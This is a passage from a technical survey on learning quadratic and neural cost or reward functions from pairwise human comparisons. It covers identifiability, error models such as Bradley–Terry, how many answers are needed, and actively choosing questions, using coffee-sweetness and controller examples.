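The cost in version A is convex in the learned coordinates, because a squared distance from a fixed point is always convex. It is generally not convex in the original ones, because $\phi$ can bend the space. The drinker who likes coffee black or very sweet is a simple example. Let $\phi(s)=|s-2|$, which a network can compute with two ReLU units, and put the ideal at 2 in the learned coordinate. The cost is

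$$\big(|s-2|-2\big)^2.$$

The cost has a single dip as a function of $|s-2|$, where $s$ is the number of teaspoons of sugar. As a function of $s$ itself, the cost is 0 at zero teaspoons, 4 at two and 0 again at four. The model fits this drinker's answers, but the cost now has two dips in $s$, so finding the amount of sugar with the lowest cost is no longer an easy search.

Searching in the learned coordinates does not solve the problem, because the best point there is easy to find but may correspond to several options or to none. If the ideal were at −1 in the example, no amount of sugar would correspond to it, since $|s-2|$ is never negative. For text, the points that correspond to real answers form a complicated set, and there is no reason to expect it to be convex. A developer who uses PAL therefore has to generate candidate answers and score them one by one, as with an unrestricted reward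 model.

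## What pairwise answers can reveal about a cost

A parameter is *identifiable* if enough perfect data would determine it uniquely. Engineers and market researchers who fit a quadratic cost often want to interpret its ideal point and weights, so they need those parameters to be identifiable. Developers who train a neural reward model rarely care about its individual weights, but they need correct scores for options that nobody has compared. In both cases, collecting more answers reduces random error but can't show which of two costs is right if both predict the same answers to every question.

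### Consistent answers reveal only an order

A person who never makes a mistake chooses the option with the lower cost, whether the gap is large or small. Any increasing transformation of the cost preserves the order and therefore all the answers. For example, the costs $(s-2)^2$ and $|s-2|$ both describe a drinker whose ideal coffee has two teaspoons of sugar. Comparing pairs of coffees cannot show which cost is right, even though two extra teaspoons are four times as bad as one under the first cost and twice as bad under the second.

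Fixing the form of the cost removes most of this freedom. If the cost is quadratic with a positive definite weight matrix $M$, coffees of equal cost lie on an ellipse centred on the ideal point, with a shape that depends on $M$. A complete ranking of all possible coffees would therefore reveal the ideal point and the ratios between the entries of $M$. Only the overall scale would remain unknown, and Xu and Davenport point out that it affects neither the ideal point nor the ranking. But the ranking cannot show that the cost is quadratic, since the square root of the cost would give the same ranking.

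The size of a difference matters when a decision trades a loss on one question for a gain on another. Suppose one language model corrects a factual error in its answer to one prompt, while another improves the style of its answer to a second. Consistent comparisons show that each change is an improvement, but not which improvement is larger. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can reliably find the most preferred model from such comparisons alone. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers, and models trained with this information did better on benchmarks than models trained only on which answers people preferred.

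### What random errors add

Random errors can reveal the size of a difference, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. Let $p$ be the probability that a person chooses A over B. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$f(B)-f(A)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The costs differ by 1 if the person chooses A 73% of the time, and by about 3 if the person does so 95% of the time. Asking each question many times would therefore determine the whole cost except for an added constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for trajectories. With unlimited data, noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than error-free ones. They stress that this advantage depends heavily on the precise structure of the errors.

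The same choice frequencies imply different costs under different error models:

| How often the person chooses A | Bradley–Terry | Normally distributed errors | Bradley–Terry, with 10% of answers random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 | Infinite |

The units differ between columns, so only ratios within a column are comparable. Going from 75% to 95% multiplies the required cost difference by 2.7 under Bradley–Terry and by 2.4 under normal errors. In the last column, which uses the error model from the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments, no finite cost difference produces 95%.

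A researcher can partly test an error model by checking that the inferred differences add up along a chain of options. This test assumes that the same errors affect every pair, but some pairs are harder to judge than others. Readers may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious mistake that few people notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* represents this with a separate attention level $\beta$ for each pair:

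$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta+\beta\,\big(r(A)-r(B)\big).$$

The term $\eta$ covers habits such as choosing the first answer or the longer one. If $\eta$ and $\beta$ can vary freely between pairs, any reward fits any set of probabilities, because $\eta$ can make up the difference. Even without $\eta$, any reward that agrees with the majority on each pair fits exactly if we choose a suitable $\beta$ for each pair. The frequencies then determine only which answer in each pair has the higher reward.

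Other flexible error models have the same weakness. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets a network learn how much people's judgments of each answer vary. Multiplying all the rewards and standard deviations by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper proves that a second type of label, which gives the probability that an answer's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, can solve this problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) allows the errors for different options to be correlated, and shows that infinitely many combinations of average rewards and covariances produce the same pairwise probabilities.

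### When the answers determine a quadratic cost

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, worked out when comparisons determine both the weight matrix and the ideal point. They first suppose that a person reports the exact difference in cost for each pair. Canal and colleagues, who call the ideal point $u$, then use $v=-2Mu$, a rescaled version of the earlier substitution $b=Ma$. In the notation used here, $v=-2Ma$, and the difference becomes

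$$f(x)-f(z)=x^\top Mx-z^\top Mz+(x-z)^\top v.$$

This equation is linear in $M$ and $v$. With $d$ features, $M$ has $D=d(d+1)/2$ separate entries and $v$ has $d$. For coffees described by sugar and milk, that makes three plus two, or five unknowns. Each comparison gives one equation, whose five coefficients are

$$x_1^2-z_1^2,\quad 2(x_1x_2-z_1z_2),\quad x_2^2-z_2^2,\quad x_1-z_1,\quad x_2-z_2.$$

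These coefficients form a matrix with one row per comparison. The answers determine $M$ and $v$ if and only if this matrix has *full column rank*, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least $D+d$ independent comparisons among at least $D+d+1$ options. For coffee, the minimum is five comparisons and six coffees. If the amounts of sugar and milk are drawn at random from a continuous range, comparing each coffee with the next is enough with probability 1. Also comparing the first with the third would add nothing, because that difference is the sum of the first two.

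The condition can fail when a researcher chooses the options by hand. Suppose every coffee has either zero or two teaspoons of sugar. Then $s^2=2s$, so the column for squared sugar is twice the column for sugar. A drinker with an ideal of 2 teaspoons and a weight of 1 has a cost of 4 for zero teaspoons and 0 for two. A drinker with an ideal of 1⅓ and a weight of 3 has costs of 5⅓ and 1⅓. The difference is 4 for both drinkers, so no number of answers about these coffees can distinguish them. Including a third amount of sugar would solve the problem. The same ambiguity affects any yes-or-no feature, because it has only two values.

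People choose between two options but don't state the exact difference in cost. If they make no errors, a fixed list of coffees gives a fixed list of inequalities, which a whole region of parameter values usually satisfies. If their errors follow a known curve, such as the logistic curve, the differences can be calculated from how often people choose each option in a pair, and the rank condition applies again. Canal and colleagues prove that the errors in the estimates of $M$ and $v$ then shrink towards zero as answers accumulate, provided the list of options is suitable and the questions are chosen at random.

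Finding the ideal point requires one more step. If $M$ has full rank, then $a=-\tfrac12M^{-1}v$. If it does not, some change to the coffee has no effect on its cost, and the drinker has many ideal points. For example, let

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}-4\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This drinker wants two teaspoons of sugar and does not care about milk. Canal and colleagues choose the ideal point closest to the origin, which is (2, 0). A product designer could misread this as a preference for coffee without milk.

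A very small weight causes a similar problem. If the weight on milk is 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the second entry of $v$ moves the estimated ideal by five centilitres. This would matter to a company that used the estimate as a recipe, but it hardly matters to the drinker, so Xu and Davenport usually measure the error in the ideal point with the drinker's own weight matrix.

Interpreting $M$ through its eigenvectors, as Xu and Davenport did for the admissions records, also requires care, because eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues are not unique. With equal weights on sugar and milk, "sugar" and "milk" are eigenvectors, but so are "sugar plus milk" and "sugar minus milk". Xu and Davenport note that eigenvectors are hard to tell apart even if their eigenvalues are close but not equal.

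### Why the weights need trade-offs

Suppose a drinker's ideal coffee is (2, 2) and $M$ is diagonal, with positive weights $w_1$ on sugar and $w_2$ on milk. Assume first that the drinker makes no errors.

| Chosen | Rejected | Their costs | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (4, 2) | $w_1$ and $4w_1$ | Nothing about the weights |
| (2, 3) | (2, 4) | $w_2$ and $4w_2$ | Nothing about the weights |
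| (3, 2) | (2, 4) | $w_1$ and $4w_2$ | $w_1<4w_2$ |
| (2, 3) | (4, 2) | $w_2$ and $4w_1$ | $w_2<4w_1$ |

In each of the first two rows, the coffees differ in only one feature, so every pair of positive weights predicts the same choice. Such questions cannot show whether sugar matters more than milk, however many are asked. The last two questions make the drinker accept an error in one feature to avoid an error in the other. Together, the answers put the ratio $w_1/w_2$ between ¼ and 4. Comparing $(2+p,2)$ with $(2,2+q)$ for other values of $p$ and $q$ shows whether the ratio is above or below $q^2/p^2$, so further questions can narrow the range arbitrarily. They cannot determine the scale of the weights, because doubling both weights changes no answer.

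If the drinker makes errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, even the first two questions become informative. Suppose the drinker chooses (3, 2) over (4, 2) 95% of the time and (2, 3) over (2, 4) 68% of the time. The costs differ by $3w_1$ in the first pair and $3w_2$ in the second, so $w_1$ is about 1 and $w_2$ is about 0.25, and sugar appears to matter four times as much as milk.

Alternatively, the drinker may care equally about both but find differences in milk harder to taste. A trade-off question can help distinguish the two explanations. With weights of 1 and 0.25, the coffees (3, 2) and (2, 4) have equal costs, so the drinker should choose each half the time. A clear preference for (3, 2) would count against the inferred weights.

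### Different stage costs can rank motions alike

Trajectories create another ambiguity, because a person judges the whole motion while a controller needs a *stage cost* $\ell(s_k,u_k)$ for the state and action at each step. Take any function $\varphi$ of the state, add its value at the start of each step to the stage cost and subtract its value at the end. Over $N$ steps, the total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\big[\ell(s_k,u_k)+\varphi(s_k)-\varphi(s_{k+1})\big]=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(s_k,u_k)+\varphi(s_0)-\varphi(s_N).$$

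Every intermediate value of $\varphi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* and only the first and last values remain. If two trajectories share their first and last states, both totals change by the same amount. The new stage cost then gives the same ranking and, under the Bradley–Terry model, the same choice probabilities.

For example, suppose a machine's state is a single position $s$ and each action $u$ moves it by $u$, so that $s_{k+1}=s_k+u_k$. With $\varphi(s)=s^2$, the stage cost $4s^2+2u^2$ becomes $4s^2-2su+u^2$. Both costs are convex and quadratic, but the weight on squared effort $u^2$ drops from 2 to 1.

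| Positions over time | Total with $4s^2+2u^2$ | Total with $4s^2-2su+u^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 88 | 104 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 96 | 112 |

The first trajectory is better by 8 under both costs, so an engineer cannot learn from such pairs how much the judge minds effort. The engineer could rule out the second cost by assuming that the stage cost has no product of state and action, but the answers do not imply this.

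The two costs can lead to different actions when a controller plans over a short horizon. Suppose the controller starts at position 4 and plans one step ahead. Under the first cost, the best choice is no action. The second cost is lowest at $u=4$, which moves the machine to position 8, further from the target. This happens because subtracting $\varphi(s_1)$ lowers the cost of ending far from the target. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (2024) includes a lemma showing that the two problems have the same optimal trajectories if the controller also adds $\varphi$ of the final state to its terminal cost. With that correction, the best choice under the second cost is also no action.

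Whether the two costs are equivalent also depends on the machine. Suppose a heavier load halves the distance each unit of effort moves the machine. The first cost then gives totals of 148 and 144 for the two rows, so the gentler motion now has the lower cost. The second cost gives 160 for both. The two motions share their first and last states, so comparing them can distinguish the two costs, which no comparison of such motions could do on the lighter machine.

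Showing people more varied motions reduces the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues study rewards in which later steps count for less, and they assume that errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons of complete, infinitely long trajectories from the task's starting states leave a telescoping term undetermined, but comparisons of fragments of every length, including single steps, determine the reward for every possible step. A designer who wants a reusable stage cost therefore has a reason to include short clips that end in different states.

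### Predicting answers without finding the weights

A method can predict every answer correctly without recovering the weights a person gives to different features. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat predicting answers and recovering weights as separate goals. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The learner is passive, so it cannot choose the pairs, which come from a fixed source.

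When people make no errors, a passive learner can efficiently learn to predict answers to new pairs from the same source, whatever that source is. Ge and colleagues prove that no such guarantee exists for learning the weights. In their counterexample, one option in each pair has more of every feature. Since no weight is negative, that option wins whatever the weights are, so the answers don't help a learner estimate them.

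The same thing happens with a quadratic cost whose ideal point is known. Suppose the drinker with an ideal of (2, 2) sees only pairs such as (3, 3) and (4, 5), in which one coffee is closer to the ideal in both features. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both predict every answer. On the trade-off between (3, 2) and (2, 4), however, the first weights predict a choice of (2, 4), and the second predict (3, 2). High accuracy on new pairs from the same source is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. Similarly, the matrices that Krupa and colleagues learned for the simulated masses on springs predicted almost every answer without resembling the true ones.

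Errors in the answers can make it harder to predict the better option but easier to find the weights. If every pair is nearly a tie, errors make the answers close to coin flips, and learning to predict the better option can take an impractical number of answers. Ge and colleagues make prediction efficient again by restricting how the pairs are distributed. Errors that follow a known model help with finding the weights, because how often each option is chosen shows how far apart the two options are. The pairs must still vary enough in every combination of features. Ge and colleagues also show that a learner who chooses the questions can find the weights even when the answers contain no errors.

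### What a Bradley–Terry fit finds when its assumptions fail

A model is *misspecified* if the true function does not have the form the model assumes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* describes what fitting such a model produces. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between people's true choice probabilities and the model's, so fitting minimizes that average. The divergence is the extra loss from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

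The best fit therefore depends on which questions people answer. The drinker in the earlier example prefers both black coffee and coffee with four teaspoons of sugar to coffee with two. When the two questions were equally common, the best convex cost predicted each choice with probability 1/2. If three-quarters of the questions instead compare zero teaspoons with two, it predicts the choice of black coffee with probability 0.75. Fitting this more common question better makes the fit to the rarer one worse, so the best convex cost predicts the choice of four teaspoons over two with probability only 0.25, even though the drinker always makes that choice.

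An unrestricted reward model would predict both choices correctly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same contrast for answers from many people. A Bradley–Terry fit preserves any preference that all annotators share if each response has its own free score, but it can reverse a unanimous preference if the reward has a restricted form, such as a weighted sum of fixed features. Flexible models therefore have an advantage beyond average accuracy.

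Flexibility does not protect preferences that are less than unanimous. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, A is better than B and B is better than C, but people notice the difference between B and C far more readily than the others. At one strength of attention, the choices are as follows:

| Pair | How often people choose the better option |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A and C | 60% |
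| B and C | 88% |

The majority answer is correct for every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair ranks B first. Such a fit orders options by the sum of their win rates, which is 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 for B and 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 for A. No set of scores can reproduce all three win rates, so more data and a larger network would not change the result.

Ranking by share of wins is called a *Borda count*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that preference learning also produces a Borda count when it pools people who differ in ways that are missing from the model's input. A Borda count tends to give very strong likes and dislikes less weight than averaging everyone's rewards would. A response that most people slightly prefer can therefore win even if it is very bad for a minority.

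A larger sample does not remove this limit. The 2026 paper on what preference learning recovers tested this with small neural networks and two artificial sets of choice probabilities. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model and the other did not, but both had the same best-fitting reward. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached that best-fitting reward in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 for the set that followed the model, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 for the set that did not.

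According to the paper, the Bradley–Terry model fits whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from independent sources. The model may be misspecified for real data if developers create each chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely linked.

### The same limits for neural models

Pairwise comparisons can never identify the individual weights of a neural network. Swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but not the output. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, including its constant term, and halving the weight out of it also leaves the output unchanged. The comparisons can therefore determine at most the function that the network computes.

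Assumptions about shape decide how far the answers extend beyond the compared options. Suppose unlimited answers with Bradley–Terry errors show that coffees with zero, two and four teaspoons of sugar have costs of 4, 0 and 4, apart from an added constant. The cost of one teaspoon then depends on the assumed form:

| Assumed form | Possible cost of one teaspoon |
|---|---|
| Quadratic | Exactly 1 |
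| Any convex function | Between −2 and 2 |
| Unrestricted | Anything |

The quadratic form gives the most precise answer but is the most likely to be wrong. An unrestricted network also gives a single number, but it depends on the network's initial weights and training procedure as well as on the answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found similar accuracy on responses like those in the training data, but diverging scores on other responses. The scores diverged most between models that started from different pretraining runs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same frozen language model and the same data, and their scores differed by more than a constant offset.

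The 2026 paper uses a number called connectivity to measure how well a set of comparisons constrains such a function. For two reward functions that the network could represent, the paper divides how much they disagree on the training pairs by how much their scores differ on the options of interest. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of functions. If it is zero, some pair of functions can be indistinguishable in training and still disagree on the options of interest. For linear rewards, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero when the features fail a rank condition like that of Canal and colleagues.

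The researchers then trained linear scoring layers on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. A Skywork reward model supplied the test labels. The table also gives the average gap between the learned scores.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
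| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions, so their low connectivity makes sense. SHP had the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, which the paper attributes to its smaller score gaps. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of score gaps.

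Reward models for text also leave an unknown constant for every prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding the same number to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change the predicted choices between those answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a related point about whole subjects: if people compare poems only with other poems, their choices do not put poems on the same scale as other texts. A network will still score both a poem and a piece of code, but such comparisons give no reason to think the one with the higher score is better. A rule such as "show only answers that score above 3" has the same problem, unless the developer also collects ratings or comparisons that link the prompts.

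## How many answers are needed and how to choose the questions

Every comparison takes a person's time, and the number required depends on how many unknowns the cost has. A quadratic cost on $d$ features has $d(d+1)/2$ weights and $d$ ideal-point coordinates, so six features give 21 + 6 = 27 unknowns. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, so 100 features give 5,150 unknowns. Using the 768 numbers with which the smallest GPT-2 model represents a text as features would give 296,064. Assuming that the six features don't interact reduces the 27 unknowns to 12.

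### Why yes-or-no answers need more than the count

Exact differences in cost would determine the 27 unknowns in 27 suitable comparisons, but a yes-or-no answer shows only on which side of a boundary the parameters lie. Suppose an engineer knows a range for each unknown and wants to narrow it to a hundredth of its width. The region of possible parameters must then shrink by a factor of $100^{27}$. No question can be sure to remove more than half of the region, so the engineer may need

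$$27\log_2 100\approx 180$$

answers, even if every question is perfect and the person never makes a mistake. Mistakes raise the number further. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, each answer carries only about 0.19 bits of information, so it takes more than five of them to replace one reliable answer.

For passive data, where the learner can't choose the pairs, theorists have proved limits on the error that remains after a given number of answers. Ge and colleagues give two of these limits for linear rewards, and Canal and colleagues give one for quadratic costs.

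| Goal | Kind of answers | Answers needed to halve the guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which option is better under a linear reward | No mistakes | 2 times as many |
| Find the weights of a linear reward | Bradley–Terry errors | 4 times as many |
| Find a weight matrix and ideal points | Errors that follow a known curve | 16 times as many |

The guarantee is an upper limit, and an actual fit may improve faster. The factor of 16 probably reflects the method of proof, since the standard theory of such fits gives a factor of 4 once there are many answers. The bound for quadratic costs also gets looser if some pairs are very one-sided. The logistic curve's slope is 0.25 at a tie but only 0.045 where the costs differ by 3. The bound has the square of the smallest slope in its denominator, so including such pairs loosens it about thirtyfold. When a person almost always gives the same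 answer, a few more answers barely help to measure how large the difference is.

### Sharing a weight matrix

People who want different things may still agree on how much each feature matters. Two coffee drinkers may want different amounts of sugar, yet both may find an error of one teaspoon four times as bad as an error of one centilitre of milk. Canal and colleagues therefore fit one weight matrix for everyone and a separate ideal point for each person. With $K$ people there are $d(d+1)/2+dK$ unknowns, so each person must supply on average at least

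$$d+\frac{d(d+1)}{2K}$$

exact measurements.

| People | Measurements per person, 6 features | Measurements per person, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 5,150 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 605 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 150.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.02 | 105.05 |

Each person must still answer at least $d$ questions, because other people's answers give no information about that person's ideal point. The number of different options needed does not shrink either. The group needs at least 28 options with six features and 5,151 with 100, which may be more than a company has.

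Canal and colleagues prove that when yes-or-no answers contain errors, the number of answers needed per person follows the same pattern, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If only $r$ combinations of the features matter, a large enough group needs roughly $r$ answers from each person instead of $d$. In a simulation with ten people and ten features, where only one combination of features mattered, fitting each person separately gave worse predictions than fitting everyone together.

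The saving depends on people having the same weights. Canal and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which 48 people had compared every pair of 37 colours, described by three features. By the count above, a person modelled alone would need nine exact measurements, and a person modelled with the group just over three. With fewer than 20 answers per person, the shared matrix predicted other answers slightly better than separate matrices. With many more answers, the separate matrices did better, so these people probably did not all have exactly the same weights. The shared model also assumes that everyone is equally consistent, because under the Bradley–Terry model a person with larger weights makes fewer mistakes.

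### When each person answers only a few questions

A website may have a million users who each answer three questions. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that such data can be useless for finding the weights. If each person gives $d$ or fewer answers, even exact answers from infinitely many people give no information about the shared matrix. This holds for almost any set of options, but not for sets with a special structure.

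This is because each new person adds $d$ unknowns, which can be chosen to fit $d$ measurements under any weight matrix. Suppose a drinker reports that adding a teaspoon of sugar to black coffee lowers the cost by exactly 3, and that adding a centilitre of milk does the same. These answers fit a drinker with equal weights of 1 and an ideal of (2, 2). They also fit one with a weight of 3 on sugar, a weight of 1 on milk and an ideal of (1, 2). Two answers each from a thousand more drinkers would still not distinguish the two sets of weights. A third answer from the same drinker would help, since two teaspoons of sugar lower the cost of black coffee by 4 in the first case and by 0 in the second.

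A person's first $d$ answers are therefore needed to locate their ideal point, and only further answers can help determine the weights. With six features, seven exact answers from each of 21 people can be enough, but with 768 features, each person would have to give at least 769 answers.

Wang and colleagues showed how to avoid this limit when the options fall into simple groups. Suppose a café sells coffees with only sugar, coffees with only milk, and coffees with equal amounts of both. Only one quantity varies within each group, so a person's answers depend on two unknowns, a weight and a best amount. Two exact answers determine both. If the drinkers share the matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, the weights for the three groups are 4, 1 and 7. The 7 is the sum of all four entries, so each off-diagonal entry must be (7 − 4 − 1)/2 = 1. Different people can judge different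 groups, and a person's ideal coffee doesn't have to belong to the group they judge.

With ten features, this approach needs at least 55 such groups. Wang and colleagues simulated 80 groups with noisy yes-or-no answers, and two answers per person were enough to estimate the matrix well. However, the method needs many people. One experiment used 60 people per group and four answers each, or 19,200 answers in total, for a matrix with 55 separate entries. The estimates also got worse when the options did not fit neatly into the groups.

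### Questions that halve the region

A learner who can choose the questions needs far fewer answers than one who asks them at random. Suppose a drinker's ideal amount of sugar lies somewhere between zero and eight teaspoons. Asking the drinker to compare three teaspoons with five shows whether the ideal is below or above four, so either answer rules out half the range. Four questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to half a teaspoon. If the dividing points were random instead, it would take about 30 questions to narrow the range that far on average.

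With several unknowns, each answer cuts the region of possible parameters along a flat boundary, and a good question puts that boundary through the middle. Market researchers use this idea in *conjoint analysis*, which estimates how much each attribute of a product contributes to its appeal. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues use each respondent's earlier answers to choose questions that shrink the region as fast as possible. Their estimate is the region's *analytic centre*, the point that maximises the product of the margins by which it satisfies the constraints. For an ideal $s$ between one and three teaspoons, that product is $(s-1)(3-s)$, which is largest at two.

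In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester apply the approach to questions in which people choose among several products. They used it to help design executive education programmes, asking 354 people online to choose among four programmes at a time. Each choice gives three inequalities, because the chosen programme is preferred to each of the other three. If all four programmes seem equally likely to be chosen, one answer can cut the region to about a quarter of its size, which would take two pairwise comparisons.

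*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used a similar method for robots. The computer creates each pair of motions so that the person's choice between them will remove the most volume from the set of possible rewards. In simulated driving, this approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not create new motions for them. However, the person has to wait while the computer creates each question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) therefore generates several questions at once, although later questions in a batch cannot use the answers to earlier ones.

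A rough idea of the reward before the first question also helps. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) argues that learning from comparisons alone is very inefficient because each answer is only a yes or no. Its method, DemPref, first narrows down the reward using a person's demonstrations, which don't have to be good. In numerical experiments, DemPref was significantly more efficient than a standard method that chose its questions but had no demonstrations.

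### Guarantees for chosen questions

Ge and colleagues prove how much a learner gains by choosing the questions. For a linear reward with $m$ weights, their algorithm narrows the range of possible weights along one axis at a time, by building a pair of options whose boundary passes near the middle of what remains. If the answers contain no mistakes, the number of questions needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

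$$m\log\frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon}.$$

With six features and an error of 0.1, the algorithm needs about 20 questions. Halving the error takes about five more questions, however many the person has already answered. The algorithm must construct options with any given features, which is easy for a coffee but hard for a text.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, avoid that difficulty by asking people about hypothetical outcomes. For a car journey, the features might be duration, cost and peak acceleration. The computer finds the centre of the region of possible weights and makes up two journeys whose comparison divides the region through that centre. A person might have to choose between a journey that takes ten minutes longer and one that costs four dollars more. The number of questions needed is proportional to $n\log\kappa$, where $n$ is the number of features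 and $\kappa$ grows with the required precision. Shi and Knox suggest the analytic centre for most uses, but recommend the volumetric centre when answers are very hard to obtain, because it removes more of the region per question.

The paper describes its framework as the first reward-design method to guarantee that no answer can contradict the earlier ones, although polyhedral conjoint analysis uses much the same geometry. Each question's boundary passes through the middle of the region of weights that fit the answers so far, so some weights remain whichever answer the person gives. For the same reason, the method never detects a mistaken answer. The paper contains no experiments.

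The same approach works for quadratic costs because a difference in cost is linear in $M$ and $b=Ma$. With six features, the region to be cut has 27 dimensions, or 26 if the overall scale is fixed.

### When a chosen question gets a wrong answer

A wrong answer does more damage when later questions depend on it. Suppose a drinker's ideal is 2.4 teaspoons, but the drinker mistakenly says that five teaspoons is better than three. A method that halves the range will ask only about amounts between four and eight after that. Correct answers will push the estimate down towards four but never below it. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* identifies this weakness in the earlier polyhedral methods and allows for errors when choosing questions. An unlikely answer then makes some weights less probable but does not exclude them.

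Ge and colleagues instead repeat each question and follow the majority. If there is no clear majority, the true weights probably lie close to the boundary, and the algorithm stops searching along that axis. The required number of repetitions is proportional to $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer when the weights are just far enough from the boundary to matter. With six features, an allowed error of 0.1 and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, $p$ is only 0.511, and this expression is about 8,000. The example is extreme because rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so a person prefers even the best possible option to the worst only 73% of the time. A more consistent person would need far fewer repetitions. But people may remember their previous answer, in which case asking again adds little information.

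A better way to limit mistakes is to choose questions that the person can answer easily. Suppose two cost functions are equally likely to be right. If both predict a 50% chance that the person will choose A, the answer gives no information about which is right. If one predicts a 95% chance of A and the other a 95% chance of B, the answer gives about 0.71 bits of information. Averaged over the two cost functions, the predicted chance of A is 50% for both questions, so a method that ranks questions only by how uncertain the answer is would rank them equally.

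### Questions aimed at the best option

A designer who only wants the best option does not need an accurate cost everywhere. Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, developed a method for this purpose, called GLISp. It represents the cost as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the options tried so far, and a convex program chooses the weights to fit the answers. The cost itself can have many dips. Each question compares the best option so far with a new one, which the method finds by minimising

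$$a(x)=\frac{\hat f(x)}{\Delta\hat f}-\delta z(x).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the fitted cost and $\Delta\hat f$ its range over the options already tried. The function $z$ is zero at those options and grows with distance from them. If a drinker has tried one and three teaspoons of sugar, $z$ is 0.46 at two teaspoons and 1.56 at six. The constant $\delta$ sets how strongly the search favours unexplored options. If $\delta$ is zero, the search may miss the best option, and if it is very large, the answers no longer affect the search.

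On standard test functions with two to eight variables, GLISp generally came closer to the true minimum than a method based on Bayesian optimisation with the same number of comparisons, and it usually needed less computing time. But Bemporad and Piga show an example in which the fitted cost looks quite different from the true one, and they warn that the fitted cost may not predict comparisons between options far from those already tried.

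Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, used GLISp to tune three settings of a controller for a simulated chemical reactor and five for a simulated car. Each case took 49 comparisons, all made by Zhu. For the reactor, the result was similar to that of an automatic search with a hand-written score. For the car, they had failed to write a suitable score, but the comparisons led to a controller they found satisfactory.

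Later versions of GLISp use information beyond the comparisons. *C-GLISp* (2021) uses the person's judgments of whether each trial was feasible and whether it was satisfactory, and *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) adds sensor measurements. All these versions search for good settings for one task, so the person may have to start again if the task changes.

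### Can flexible models choose their questions?

A neural reward model has too many weights to track the region of their possible values. Christiano and colleagues instead chose questions by how much their three networks disagreed. They called this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random. Missing answers can make networks disagree, but so can their random starting weights.

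A *Gaussian process* is a flexible model that estimates its own uncertainty at every option, which makes choosing questions easier. Kochenderfer and Sadigh (2020) used one to represent people's preferences between robot trajectories in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Their simulations and user study suggest that it can learn rewards efficiently without assuming a fixed form. These results show that choosing questions does not require a linear or quadratic cost, but they are only indirect evidence about large networks that score text. Ge and colleagues point out that developers of language models select their pairs carefully. But developers typically do this before collecting any answers, so they cannot adapt the questions to what people say.

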